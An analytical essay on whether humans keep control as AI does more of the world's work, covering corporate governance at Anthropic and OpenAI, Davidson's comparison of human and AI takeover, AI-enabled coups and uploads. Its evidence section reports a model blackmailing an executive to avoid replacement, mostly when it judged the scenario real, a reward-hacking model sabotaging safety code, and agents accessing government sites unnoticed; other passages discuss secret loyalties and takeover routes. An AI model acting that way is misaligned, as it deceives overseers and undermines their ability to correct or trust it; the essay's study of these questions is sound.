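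Shareholders also have a fairly simple aim, a higher return, and the share price gives them a rough daily measure of it. People want many things from a civilisation, including safety, freedom and a say in how their children grow up, and no price measures them all. Investors can also spread their risk. Someone who held shares in 500 companies lost little when the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, but humanity cannot spread its risk across several civilisations.

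The assumption that the same safeguards would still work is the hardest part of the argument to defend. So far, humans have run the courts, the rival companies and the funds. But in the scenario in the table, AI systems would manage companies, advise their owners and do most of the monitoring.

| Safeguard | What it depends on | Whether it would survive |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive pay | A manager who wants money | Not for an AI manager, whose goals people would have to shape and check directly |
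| Debt | Lenders who can seize assets | Yes, while courts can enforce contracts against AI-run firms |
| Takeovers | Rival managers who would run the firm differently | Weakly, if the same AI would run it under any owner |
| Boards | Directors who can understand a plan and reject it | Only if they have information that the managing AI has not filtered |
| Law | Judges, and officers who carry out their rulings | Only if people can still enforce a judgment |
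| Right to sell | Something else worth buying | Against one company, but not against a whole economy run by AI |

AI could make some of these safeguards stronger. If an AI adviser could do the $100,000 investigation and campaign for $1,000, the shareholder with 0.01% would make $4,000 by stopping the waste, so her free-rider problem would nearly disappear. An AI manager might also have no use for perks such as a private jet.

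These benefits depend partly on whether the monitors are independent. Suppose an auditor, a shareholder's adviser and a regulator's analyst each miss one fraud in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, only one fraud in a thousand will get past all three. If they all use the same model and share its blind spots, they may all miss the same one in ten, and the managing AI may have those blind spots too. In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management arm replaced outside firms' advice on how to vote its American shares with an in-house AI platform. This moved some of the monitoring from human advisers to AI, though people at JPMorgan are still responsible for the votes.

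Aligned AI would not remove the problem either, because executives, not shareholders, usually control a company's AI. Fraudulent executives would need fewer human accomplices who might betray them, just as rulers with loyal AI systems would.

Shareholders' experience therefore gives some reason to hope that people could live well without controlling AI themselves, as long as human institutions could still overrule the systems. It gives much less reason for that hope if humans have control only on paper and can't overrule the systems in practice.

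### Anthropic's shares and its trust

The best-known AI companies separated ownership from control on purpose, rather than drifting into management control because their shareholders were too scattered. They used legal devices like those that Berle and Means found in about a fifth of the companies they studied. One of those companies was the car maker Dodge Brothers, where the bank Dillon, Read controlled assets of about $130 million through voting shares that had cost less than $2.25 million.

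Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange in November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of shares.

| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the co-founders | Yes | One vote a share; 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| N | Business partners | Yes | None, except where the law requires |
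| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters |

Like Luxembourg in the early Council of Ministers, the Class A shareholders have votes but cannot change the outcome. Even if they all voted the same way, they would lose by 49.9% to 50.1%. According to the filing, as reported by Lichtenberg, they generally cannot affect the outcome of any vote, "regardless of how they vote". Investors still bought about $81 billion of these shares, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). If Anthropic gave every adult on Earth the same number of Class A shares, they would all have an equal stake and an equal vote, but even together they could change almost nothing.

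The co-founders can keep this majority without owning much of the company. At the time of the filing, each held about 240 million Class A shares, together roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of that stake, which would not reduce the Class F vote. But if most of the co-founders cannot agree, the Class F vote is split in the same proportions as the Class A vote. The Class F vote ends once fewer than three of the seven have belonged to the holding company for 90 days. After that, directors would serve staggered three-year terms, which make a hostile takeover harder, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains.

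The general vote elects only three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects and can remove the other four. According to the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston, Trust-appointed directors became a majority in April 2026. Existing trustees choose new ones after notifying a board committee that includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder.

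The Trust has no authority over strategy or daily management, so its control in practice depends on whether trustees would replace directors who supported a dangerous decision. The co-founders helped choose the first trustees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. He expects the founders to largely run the company until enough of them leave, and then the Trust to take over.

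Companies without votes can still have leverage through contractual rights, which would not appear in any calculation of voting power. Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock after the offering and Google 13.4%, all of it non-voting. Zinner explains that suppliers' contracts determine when Anthropic can draw some of its financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent for computing equipment. He adds that this does not show that any supplier has used those rights to pressure the company.

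### OpenAI's foundation and company

OpenAI had only submitted its listing documents confidentially, as Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, so outsiders know less about its arrangements. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time. The Foundation therefore had control when the company reorganised in October 2025, even though it owned 26% and Microsoft owned about 27%. Employees and other investors owned the rest.

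It is less clear whether the Foundation would use its control against the company, because mostly the same people run both. *OpenAI Report Card*, written by critics, counts 11 directors on the Foundation's board, nine of whom also sit on the company's. At the end of 2025 the Foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Delaying a profitable model could cost the Foundation a lot of money, which creates a conflict of interest even though the money is meant for charity.

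Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). But under the company's internal rules, the chief executive or someone he designates normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The committee's veto could give it effective control over releases if it learns of a problem in time and is willing to act.

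OpenAI's history shows how a formal power can fail. On 17 November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, as it was entitled to do. Investors objected, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Four days later Altman was set to return, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

The employees had no vote on the matter, but the company could not run without them. They used this leverage to support the chief executive, but employees at another company might use it to support a board that wanted to stop its chief executive. If AI systems had been doing the employees' work, a threat to resign would have had little effect, and the result would have depended on whose instructions the systems followed.

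## Rule by a few humans compared with rule by AI systems

If AI systems do most of the world's work, they might follow the instructions of a few people (owner rule) or of nobody (AI rule). Most people lose their influence in both cases, but under owner rule some humans still decide where civilisation goes. It is not obvious that everyone else should care about this difference.

Whether rule by a few humans would be better or worse than rule by AI systems depends partly on what each kind of ruler would do with the future, including whether ordinary people would live well or survive at all. It also depends on whether anyone could later undo the rulers' power, and on whether the rulers wrong the people they rule, even if things turn out well. These standards can conflict. A wise AI system that nobody could remove might use the future better than a vain dictator whose regime will probably collapse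 in forty years.

### Davidson's argument

Tom Davidson argues that it might be worse for a person or small group to use AI to take over the world than for an AI system to take over for itself. He makes this argument in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a rough note that the research organisation Forethought published in January 2025 and updated that May.

Davidson first compares how humans and AI systems get their values. Evolution often favoured people who were selfish or cruel when they could get away with it, and people still benefit from selfishness. AI developers, by contrast, choose much of what they reward in training, and can monitor a system's actions and even its thinking. He considered the models of early 2025 much more patient, honest and selfless than humans.

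But a human or AI system that seizes power is unlikely to be typical of its kind. If an AI system takes over, its developers have failed to make it accept human control, and they may also have failed to give it good values. A human who takes over is more likely than most people to have the "dark triad" of personality traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy).

### Selection among those who seize power

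A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this selection can matter. Suppose 90% of possible AI systems and 80% of possible humans have good values. A good AI system has a 1% chance of seizing power and a bad one a 50% chance. A good human has a 0.1% chance and a bad one a 2% chance.

Out of 1,000 AI systems, 9 of the 900 good ones and 50 of the 100 bad ones seize power, so 9 in 59, or about 15%, of those that seize power are good. Out of 10,000 humans, 8 of the 8,000 good ones and 40 of the 2,000 bad ones seize power, so 8 in 48, or about 17%, are good. Although 90% of all the AI systems are good, compared with 80% of the humans, the AI systems that seize power are no more likely to be good than the humans who do.

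The result is sensitive to the inputs. Each row below changes one of them and keeps the rest.

| Assumption | Good AI systems among those that seize power | Good humans among those who seize power |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 15% | 17% |
| Good AI systems have a 10% chance of seizing power | 64% | 17% |
| Only 10% of AI systems are good | 0.2% | 17% |
| Bad humans have a 10% chance of seizing power | 15% | 4% |

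Davidson has a reason to favour something like the second row. He thinks whether a system seizes power depends mainly on its respect for the law and other people's authority, and only partly on whether its long-term goals are good. Developers might teach it good goals and still fail to teach it restraint. A takeover would then be strong evidence that the system lacked restraint but only moderate evidence that it had bad goals.

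The calculation also treats all bad rulers as equally bad. On a scale where a good ruler scores 100 and a bad AI system, which lets humanity die out, scores 0, a bad human ruler might score 20. Human takeover then averages about 33 on the original numbers, and AI takeover about 15. If the bad human is instead a sadist who scores −50, the average for human takeover falls to −25.

Someone who agrees with Davidson about which takeover is worse might still put more effort into preventing the other. On the original numbers, a given AI system is about twelve times as likely to seize power as a given human.

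### Easy and hard alignment

In a LessWrong comment on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote that Davidson is right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard. Hubinger expected alignment to get harder as developers relied more on rewarding results, such as a program that passes its tests. Davidson acknowledges that automated rewards could instil drives such as making progress every minute and avoiding anything unnecessary for the task, and that a system with those drives might waste much of the future.

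Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Problem* that superintelligent AI would very likely pursue the wrong goals, and that if researchers build it with anything like current methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. One LessWrong commenter argued that good behaviour in training would not be reassuring, because a capable enough system would behave well whatever its goals, to earn the reward, until it had a chance to take over. For someone who believes this, the conditioning step hardly matters for AI, since the system's values were almost certainly bad to begin with.

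Davidson expects AI systems to care at least about things that people can recognise, because he thinks the world divides naturally into concepts that humans and machines both learn. A critic pointed to systems that had learned the wrong goal, such as one that identified rulers in medical images instead of tumours. Another commenter answered that such cases show only that a system may learn a goal its trainers didn't intend, since a ruler is still an ordinary human concept. The critic agreed, and conceded that his belief that more complex systems would have stranger goals was an intuition.

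One commenter suggested that people working on alignment compare worlds where it barely fails with worlds where it barely succeeds, since those are the worlds where extra effort could change the outcome. A slightly misaligned AI system is more likely than a badly misaligned one to keep some human values. AI rule therefore looks better in this comparison than it does across all possible failures, but the comparison does not help if failures are rarely slight.

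### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Davidson relied on how pleasant models were in early 2025, and several commenters objected that the models were only acting. One compared Claude to an alien that is nice because it knows people would otherwise kill it. Another asked whether Claude would turn nasty if someone fooled it into thinking it had taken over the world.

Nobody seems to have run exactly that test, but *Agentic Misalignment* (Anthropic, 2025) came close. The researchers gave models access to a fictional company's email, which showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model. In one version, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs. In another, it tried blackmail in 55% of the runs where it stated that the scenario was real, but only 7% of those where it stated that the scenario was a test. The researchers designed the scenario to leave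 the model few other options, but the second result is a reason to distrust good behaviour under observation.

Hubinger's worry about rewarding results also gained support. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), he and other researchers studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. It then sabotaged code for safety research in 12% of tests. After the usual conversational training, it behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted on its own.

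AI systems have since misbehaved outside experiments. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and that the company had not noticed at the time (Görgen, 2026, *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*). This counts against Davidson's assumption that developers can easily watch what their systems do. The same month, the AI researcher Paul Christiano said he saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

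This evidence makes the friendliness of chatbots a weaker premise than it was when Davidson wrote, though it doesn't show that AI systems want to rule or that they would be cruel if they did.

### What AI would change about a human ruler

People know roughly what humans want. Most like friendship, love, games and comfort, and one LessWrong commenter argued that nearly everything people want beyond their physical needs involves other people. Even a tyrant who wants everyone to cower needs other people alive. Few humans would therefore choose extinction, while an AI system might cause it as a side effect of pursuing an unrelated goal.

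Another commenter doubted that history supports this, since conquerors spared people partly because they needed them. He argued that Hitler protected his inner circle, but might have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced anyone on Earth with an AI system he preferred. The commenter also expected AI companions to be funnier, kinder and more attractive than people, which would give an uncaring dictator little reason to keep people alive. The commenter's opponent thought that most people want human company too strongly to accept AI companions as a replacement.

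Human rulers sleep, age and die, and they can be assassinated. Their heirs may be kinder. But advanced AI could keep watch while a ruler sleeps, protect him from attack, and perhaps provide medicine that keeps him alive indefinitely.

Distance might limit the damage a human dictator does. Even very power-hungry people seldom have strong preferences about other galaxies, so one commenter imagined a future that is bad near the dictator and fairly good almost everywhere else. Someone replied that a dictator who wanted to live as long as physics allows would send machines to collect those galaxies' energy for himself.

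On the other hand, humans are more likely than AI systems to hurt people out of revenge or for pleasure. Davidson hopes that a ruler would behave better once his power was secure, since people with dark triad traits often mistreat others to get something, and he would already have everything. But this reasoning doesn't apply to a ruler who enjoys cruelty, and AI would give him more ways to be cruel.

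Davidson gives great weight to competence. A human ruler might mishandle a threat from a rival or fail to contain a technology that could destroy civilisation, while an AI system able to take over would be too intelligent to make such errors. A human ruler could also avoid these errors by following AI advice. AI would therefore make a foolish ruler who listens to it much less dangerous, but it would also weaken the protection that old age and assassination provide against a malicious ruler.

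### Whether anyone could undo it

Extinction is permanent, but the commenter who disagreed about Hitler argued that even if he had killed most of humanity and enslaved the rest, the survivors would have had some chance of a better world later. This is a strong reason to prefer human rulers if AI rule would probably kill everyone, but it doesn't apply if AI systems would keep people alive and comfortable.

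The survivors' chance depends on whether the ruler still needs other people. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) explains that the most capable officials are also the most dangerous to a dictator, so dictators tend to prefer loyal but mediocre ones and govern badly as a result. AI could watch officials or replace them. A Chinese system called Zero Trust compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began abandoning it in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored.

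Gunitsky argues that a dictator who automates his officials' jobs comes to depend on the few engineers who maintain the systems and whose work he cannot judge. He calls them "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who protected emperors and sometimes deserted them. The engineers could delay a warning or quietly degrade a camera feed while a rival marched on the capital. Russia already treats technology workers carefully, and gave them deferments from conscription when they began to leave in 2022.

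Most autocracies would also have to rent advanced AI from foreign companies. In June 2026 a US government order barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut them off for every customer until the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

These weaknesses would last only while AI systems need human engineers and foreign suppliers. Gunitsky expects AI systems to need engineers for the foreseeable future, though he mentions a prominent AI researcher who disagrees.

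Ordinary people can also use AI against their rulers. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, finds that AI gives authoritarian leaders scale, speed and efficiency, but also helps activists to organise and makes corruption harder to hide. Activists need access to good AI for this, and the owners in the test case could deny it to them.

### Whether the rulers wrong the ruled

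Neither kind of ruler has the consent of the ruled, and both leave everyone else at their mercy, which Pettit regards as a loss of freedom even when the ruler is kind. Human usurpers also break laws and promises they could have kept, and treat their moral equals as inferiors. If an AI system is not morally responsible for what it does, the blame for its rule falls on whoever built and released it. Some people might therefore find it more insulting to live under a human tyrant than under a machine, while others might prefer a human ruler, who could at least feel ashamed.

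One LessWrong commenter proposed an AI "guardian" that would form a branch of a world government for a fixed term, after which humanity could choose a different model or end the arrangement. If people could really do that, they would not be under AI rule as defined here, and they would have less reason to complain than the subjects of a human dictator for life. By this standard, consent and a way to remove the ruler matter more than whether the ruler is human.

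### How a small group could take control

How bad a human ruler would be depends partly on how people get the job. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, identify three features of advanced AI that would make it easier for a small group, or even one person, to seize power in an established democracy:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them, so nobody would be left to refuse an illegal order.
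- Developers could build in secret loyalties. A military robot might pass every security test and later take part in a coup, and AI systems could pass the loyalty on to the next generation they help design.
- A few people could have exclusive access to superhuman abilities in weapons design, strategy, persuasion or hacking.

Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, giving several independent parties access to the best systems, and using more than one AI supplier for critical government work.

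*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in Forethought's newsletter in November, estimates a roughly 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. This estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI is aligned. For someone who thinks there is a 40% chance that both assumptions hold, these cases add about 9 percentage points to the overall chance of that outcome.

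Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic head of government who allies with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8%, because the company's government could see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

nonplus bases the figure on gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, and gives wide ranges. It is best read as one informed person's judgment that the danger is substantial. The ranking of routes may be more useful than the total. An autocrat who wins the AI race has probably already survived a contest that rewards ruthlessness, while an elected leader has at least had to persuade voters. One LessWrong commenter expected the typical result of people stealing a model to be worse than a typical AI takeover,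 and concluded that companies should guard their models more closely.

### How many rulers would be best

Twenty-five rulers could have very different values or almost identical ones. Forethought has modelled how the value of the future might change with the number of people in charge.

In its main model, rulers bid for the resources of space. Most of them care only about nearby galaxies, so the distant ones are cheap. A few rulers have the correct moral views and devote their resources to acting on them, and a few others are equally devoted to incompatible aims. If each of these two groups makes up one in 10,000 people and the rulers are a random sample of humanity, the expected share of distant resources put to good use is as follows.

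| Number of rulers | Expected share put to good use |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0.25% |
| 1,000 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% |

A group of 25 rulers probably includes nobody of either kind. A group of more than about 100,000 almost certainly includes some of both, and adding more rulers does not change the balance between them.

Larger ruling groups can also more easily fund things that every member values a little. Suppose each ruler values a unit spent on some shared good a hundredth as much as a unit spent on her own projects. If every ruler contributes one unit, each loses one and gains a hundredth for every contributor, so they come out ahead only if there are more than 100 of them. Rulers who disagree can also challenge one another, whereas a lone dictator may hear only from flatterers.

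Having more rulers increases the chance of conflict and of including someone who would wreck everything. If one person in a million would do that and had the means, a group of a million rulers would have about a 63% chance of including at least one such person. Forethought weighed these effects in its models and estimated that the best number of rulers is between about 10,000 and a million. It suspects that the true figure is higher, partly because a single person probably could not destroy so much.

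These numbers should not reassure the thousand owners. People who seize power together usually know one another and think alike, so a thousand of them might have less varied moral views than a few dozen strangers. The models also assume that some moral views are correct. They measure only how well the rulers would use the future, and ignore that even a million rulers would leave more than eight billion people without a say. A world run by copies of one AI system might have no more moral variety than a dictatorship.

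### From human rule to AI rule

Rule by a few owners would become rule by AI systems if the owners could no longer change what their systems do. Kulveit and colleagues describe a pressure to hand decisions over to AI, which comes from competition with rivals. A single group in secure control of the whole world could keep human oversight even if it was slow, because nobody could overtake the group. Ten rival dictators might not be able to do this unless they could make binding agreements. Dividing power among more rulers may therefore make it harder for any of them to stay in control, though it may also improve their values.

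Even without competition, the rulers' wish to be safe from other people could have the same effect. A dictator who fears his engineers has a reason to let AI systems maintain and retrain themselves. He then no longer has to worry about people betraying him, but nobody around him can tell whether the systems are still loyal.

Power lost in this way could pass to many AI systems rather than one. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* uses the term "power shift" for an outcome in which many actors still share power but none is human.

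Rose Hadshar reports in *New 80k problem profile* that some people reject the distinction between human and AI takeover. They expect most takeovers to involve both, so that nobody could tell at the time which was happening, and they think most of the future's value would be lost either way. The first claim is plausible, since a human ruler would see, decide and act largely through AI, and an AI ruler would probably start out inside a human organisation. The second assumes that human and AI rulers would both use the future badly. Even if they did, it would matter to the survivors whether a human ruler could still change his mind and give some power back. A ruler who had always followed his AI systems' advice might not discover that he had lost control until he first disagreed with it.

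## Enhanced, uploaded and AI-merged people as members of humanity

A ruler who follows a separate AI's advice on everything is still a human being. If the AI were implanted in his brain, or if he were a program copied from a human brain, it would be less clear whether a human was in charge, and so whether humanity had kept its influence over civilisation.

An enhanced person is a biological human with a body or brain altered by technology, such as an implant or gene editing. An upload, or brain emulation, is a program that reproduces the workings of a particular person's brain. An AI-merged person makes decisions so closely with an AI system that it is hard to separate the person's contribution from the system's.

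### Implants and emulations in 2026

Today's brain implants are medical devices for people with serious disabilities. Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive one from Elon Musk's company Neuralink, can move a cursor with his mind, according to Vance's *The Merge*. In November 2026 the company said that American regulators had approved its first pivotal trial, a late-stage test that could support an application to sell the device. More than 30 people had taken part in its studies by then, according to Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*.

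China already allows the sale of implanted brain-computer interfaces. It registered one called NEO in March 2026, and a patient in Shanghai with impaired hand function received the first commercial one on 13 July, according to China Economic Net's *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* (2026). These devices restore some of the function lost to injury or disease, but they do not yet make anyone more capable than a healthy person with a keyboard.

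Emulation is much further off. The *Research Report* of the 2025 State of Brain Emulation project distinguishes a simulation, which only has to match a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which has to produce them through the same internal dynamics, so a chatbot that perfectly imitated a dead man would not be an upload of him. Even a minimal emulation needs nearly all of a brain's neurons and an accurate map of the connections between them. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* shows the cost of mapping falling from about $16,000 per neuron in 1986 towards $1 by 2030. At $1 per neuron, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons in one human brain would still cost nearly $100 billion.

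Emulating a brain requires a map of its neurons and knowledge of how they behave. *The state of brain emulation report 2025 launched* describes a widening gap between what researchers can map and what they can record. As of 2025, nobody had faithfully simulated even the nematode, a worm with 302 neurons, according to Asterisk's *We can must and will simulate nematode brains* (2025). The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human brain emulation a few decades away, though AI could speed up the research.

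### Four tests of membership

The test of biological descent counts anyone with human parents as human. This rightly includes Arbaugh, and it would include a child with edited genes. But it excludes an upload who remembers her wedding and wants to see her grandchildren. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, suggest that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. Equal moral status doesn't make someone human, since an intelligent visitor from another planet might have it too. But the upload has far more in common with her grandchildren than the visitor does. The descent test can also include too much, because after enough generations of gene editing, our descendants might resemble us no more than we resemble the fish we descend from.

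An upload passes the test that Derek Parfit set out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit held that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, which consists of overlapping chains of memories, intentions and character traits. A woman of eighty may remember nothing about being five, but she remembers being fifty, and at fifty she remembered being twenty. Parfit thought the cause of the continuity made no difference. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) similarly hold that a person could survive being emulated, much as a patient survives a coma.

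This test cannot explain why a newborn baby is human, because a baby does not continue any earlier person's life. It also allows unlimited change. Someone who keeps 95% of her traits each year stays closely connected to her recent self, but after a century she has only about 0.6% of her original traits (0.95¹⁰⁰).

Continuity of values or culture might seem more important to being human than bodies or memories, but that standard could also include AI systems. Heavily modified colonists on Mars who still told their children the old stories and cared about fairness would have a good claim to belong to humanity, but an AI system trained on human writing could value the same things. If that made it human, its rule would count as human rule, even though nobody alive could overrule it.

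The remaining test is recognition by existing humans, which would make membership a little like citizenship. An upload would pass if her family, employer and local court all treated her as the same woman. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that if special treatment depends on belonging to a community, digital administrators and personal assistants may qualify too, perhaps ahead of distant human strangers. Recognition can also wrongly exclude humans, as it did when slaveholders refused to treat slaves as equals.

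| Who | Descent | Psychological continuity | Values or culture | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person with a brain implant | Yes | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly |
| Upload of a living person | No | Yes | Yes, at first | Uncertain |
| Newborn baby | Yes | No | Not yet | Yes |
| AI system with human values | No | No | Yes | Depends on public opinion |

Combining the first two tests handles these cases best. Someone belongs to humanity if she has human parents or continues the life of someone who had them. The combined test includes the baby and the upload but not the AI system. It does not settle what to do about copies or minds that change greatly over time.

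### Handing decisions to an AI aide

An AI-merged person passes the combined test no matter how much her AI system does for her, so we cannot use the test to tell whether she is still the one deciding. Suppose Elena runs a national electricity grid and makes 100 kinds of decision. She gets an AI aide that takes these over one kind at a time, starting with arranging her meetings. It then answers routine letters, picks the reports she reads, buys fuel, and chooses which districts lose power in a shortage. Eventually it makes every decision she used to make.

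No single step looks like the end of human control, since Elena could have given any of these tasks to a human deputy. But the number of tasks she delegates is a poor guide to how much control she keeps. She could delegate all 100 and still have effective control if she could notice and reverse any decision she disliked. If the third task were choosing what she reads, however, she could lose much of her control at that step, because she would object only to things the aide let her see.

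Speed also matters. If the aide makes 10,000 decisions a day, of which she would reject 1%, and she has time to check 20 at random, she will catch about one of the 500 bad decisions made every five days. She might still control general policy by changing the aide's instructions, while losing control of the details.

The aide might also come to shape what she wants. The grid would still run as she wanted if she changed her mind, so she passes the test of effective control. But if the aide can determine whether she changes her mind, the aide has at least as much control as she does.

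Human control may therefore not end at any exact step. It weakens as Elena becomes less able to notice, reverse or independently judge what the aide does, which could happen early, late or never.

Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D call combinations like this blended agents, because their agency comes partly from humans and partly from AI systems. They would regard some blended agents as augmented humans, with AI merely improving a person's abilities. Others might be a new kind of entity, such as a government that leaves planning to AI services and some of the judgments to people. Elena starts out as an augmented human, but once she can no longer correct the aide, describing the pair that way would be misleading.

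### Whether the aide is part of the person

Someone might reply that Elena has lost nothing, because the aide has become part of her. Clark and Chalmers give the best-known argument for this kind of view in *The Extended Mind*, where they deny that a mind has to stop at the skull. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes useful information in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that he believed the museum was there even before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for other people. He always carries it and trusts it automatically.

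Gertler separates the claim that a device such as a calculator can be part of how a person thinks from the more contentious claim that a person's beliefs can be outside her brain. Critics such as Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that a tool does not become part of a mind just because the mind constantly interacts with it. They add that the marks in Otto's notebook have meaning only because people give it to them, whereas thoughts have meaning of their own.

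Clark has since applied the idea to AI in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), arguing that it is human nature to build "hybrid thinking systems" out of whatever is available. Unlike a notebook, though, Elena's aide makes suggestions. In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) use the word "midtended" for what lies between a person's own intended creation and the work of an external process. If the aide finishes Elena's half-written sentence and she accepts it with a nod, the thought is not clearly hers or the aide's.

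The aide could be part of Elena's mind without being under her control. A brain tumour, for example, is inside a person and can change her decisions in ways she doesn't control. Clark and Chalmers hold that trusting a tool automatically helps make it part of the mind, but that trust also makes the tool's mistakes harder to catch. If the aide is part of Elena's mind and a company can update it overnight, the company can alter her mind while she sleeps.

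### Copies and votes

Anyone with enough hardware could copy an upload, which creates a problem that enhanced people do not. Suppose one member of an electorate of 1,000 is an upload who makes 999 copies of herself. If every copy can vote, she and her copies have 1,000 of the 1,999 votes. As long as they agree, they win every majority vote, however the other 999 people vote.

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, expected that "one man, one vote" would need substantial changes for this reason. Bostrom and Shulman argue that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a society must either change the rule or regulate the creation of such minds. They propose, among other options, that the person who makes the copies should share her voting power with them. In the example, the 1,000 versions would have one vote between them, and the other voters would keep their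 influence.

Splitting one vote among a thousand versions of a person seems fair on the day of the copying, when they all want the same things. Thirty years later they may have different jobs, friends and politics, yet each would still have a thousandth of a vote because one of them made copies long ago. Giving each a full vote after a waiting period would respect their separate lives, but would reward anyone who made copies long enough before an election. Someone could also easily evade a rule about copies by designing a million new minds, each slightly different, with no original whose vote they would have to share.

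Stricter limits on copying have drawbacks too. One participant in the LessWrong discussion *Ideas wanted* argued that giving every copy a vote would lead societies to restrict legal copying severely or to leave a huge majority of copies without votes. Bostrom and Shulman would allow limits on the political power of illegally made copies, even though these copies have the same moral status as anyone else. Such limits remove a motive for making illegal copies, but they punish the copies for their maker's crime.

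*Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* finds some of these proposals too conservative and too anthropomorphic, as if they adapted a declaration of human rights to a world its concepts did not fit. The criticism has some merit here because equal voting requires counting people, and two copies that share their memories every evening might be two people, one person, or something in between.

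If some version of each proposal could work, the best option may be to limit how quickly anyone can create voters and to give full votes to those who already have separate lives. This would protect the existing electorate from a sudden takeover, but not from eventually becoming a small minority.

### How competition could change uploads

In a 1994 essay, Hanson asks what would happen if uploads became possible before human-level AI. In one example, an uploaded contract lawyer is willing to be copied as long as each new copy's wages make its life worth living. Investors could lend each copy the price of its hardware, and she would keep making copies until wages fell to the lowest level she accepted. Other lawyers would lose their jobs, and many of the remaining ones would be copies of her.

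The same process would favour people who accepted low pay and long hours, and lenders would look for them because they were likely to repay. Suppose 1,000 people upload, and one lineage of copies doubles every month while the other 999 double every year. After a year the fast lineage makes up about two-thirds of the uploaded population, and after two years more than 99.9%. Hanson thought that billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost all jobs.

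He also expected uploads' values to change. Lineages would do best if they spent little on anything that did not raise their long-term productivity. He thought the wish to have children might be the hardest value to change, even though copying a trained adult would usually be a better investment than raising a child. He expected uploads to worry less about death, too. A copy that ran out of money and lost its hardware might regard this as little worse than forgetting a party after drinking too much.

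Each copy in this story continues the life of someone with human parents, so it passes the combined test. But after enough rounds of selection, calling the copies human would tell us very little about how they lived or what they cared about. Assadi mentions an extreme possibility, raised by Nick Bostrom, that digital minds could lose conscious experience because it does not help them compete. Humanity would then keep control in name, but nobody would be left to benefit from it.

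Hanson's scenario is less likely than it seemed in 1994, because AI has advanced much faster than emulation. If AI systems can already do a job cheaply, few firms will pay for an upload to do it. But the argument about selection holds whichever comes first, because it applies to any minds that people can copy and modify cheaply. It may also apply to AI-merged people, if those who defer most to their aides outcompete the rest. It would not apply if uploads limited their own copying and could enforce the limit.

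### Whether humanity and unenhanced people both keep control

Whether humanity stays in control is a separate question from whether unenhanced people do, even though merging with AI can look like a way for people to keep up with it. According to Vance, Musk thinks that humans and machines may become one.

Suppose 1% of people, or about 80 million, merge with AI systems or upload themselves, and together make all the important decisions. They keep effective control of their AI, so a part of humanity still steers civilisation. The other 7.9 billion people have no influence. Some could not afford the procedure, and others refused it for religious reasons or because they doubted they would survive it. If we asked only whether humans were in charge, the answer would be yes, even though nearly everyone had lost their influence.

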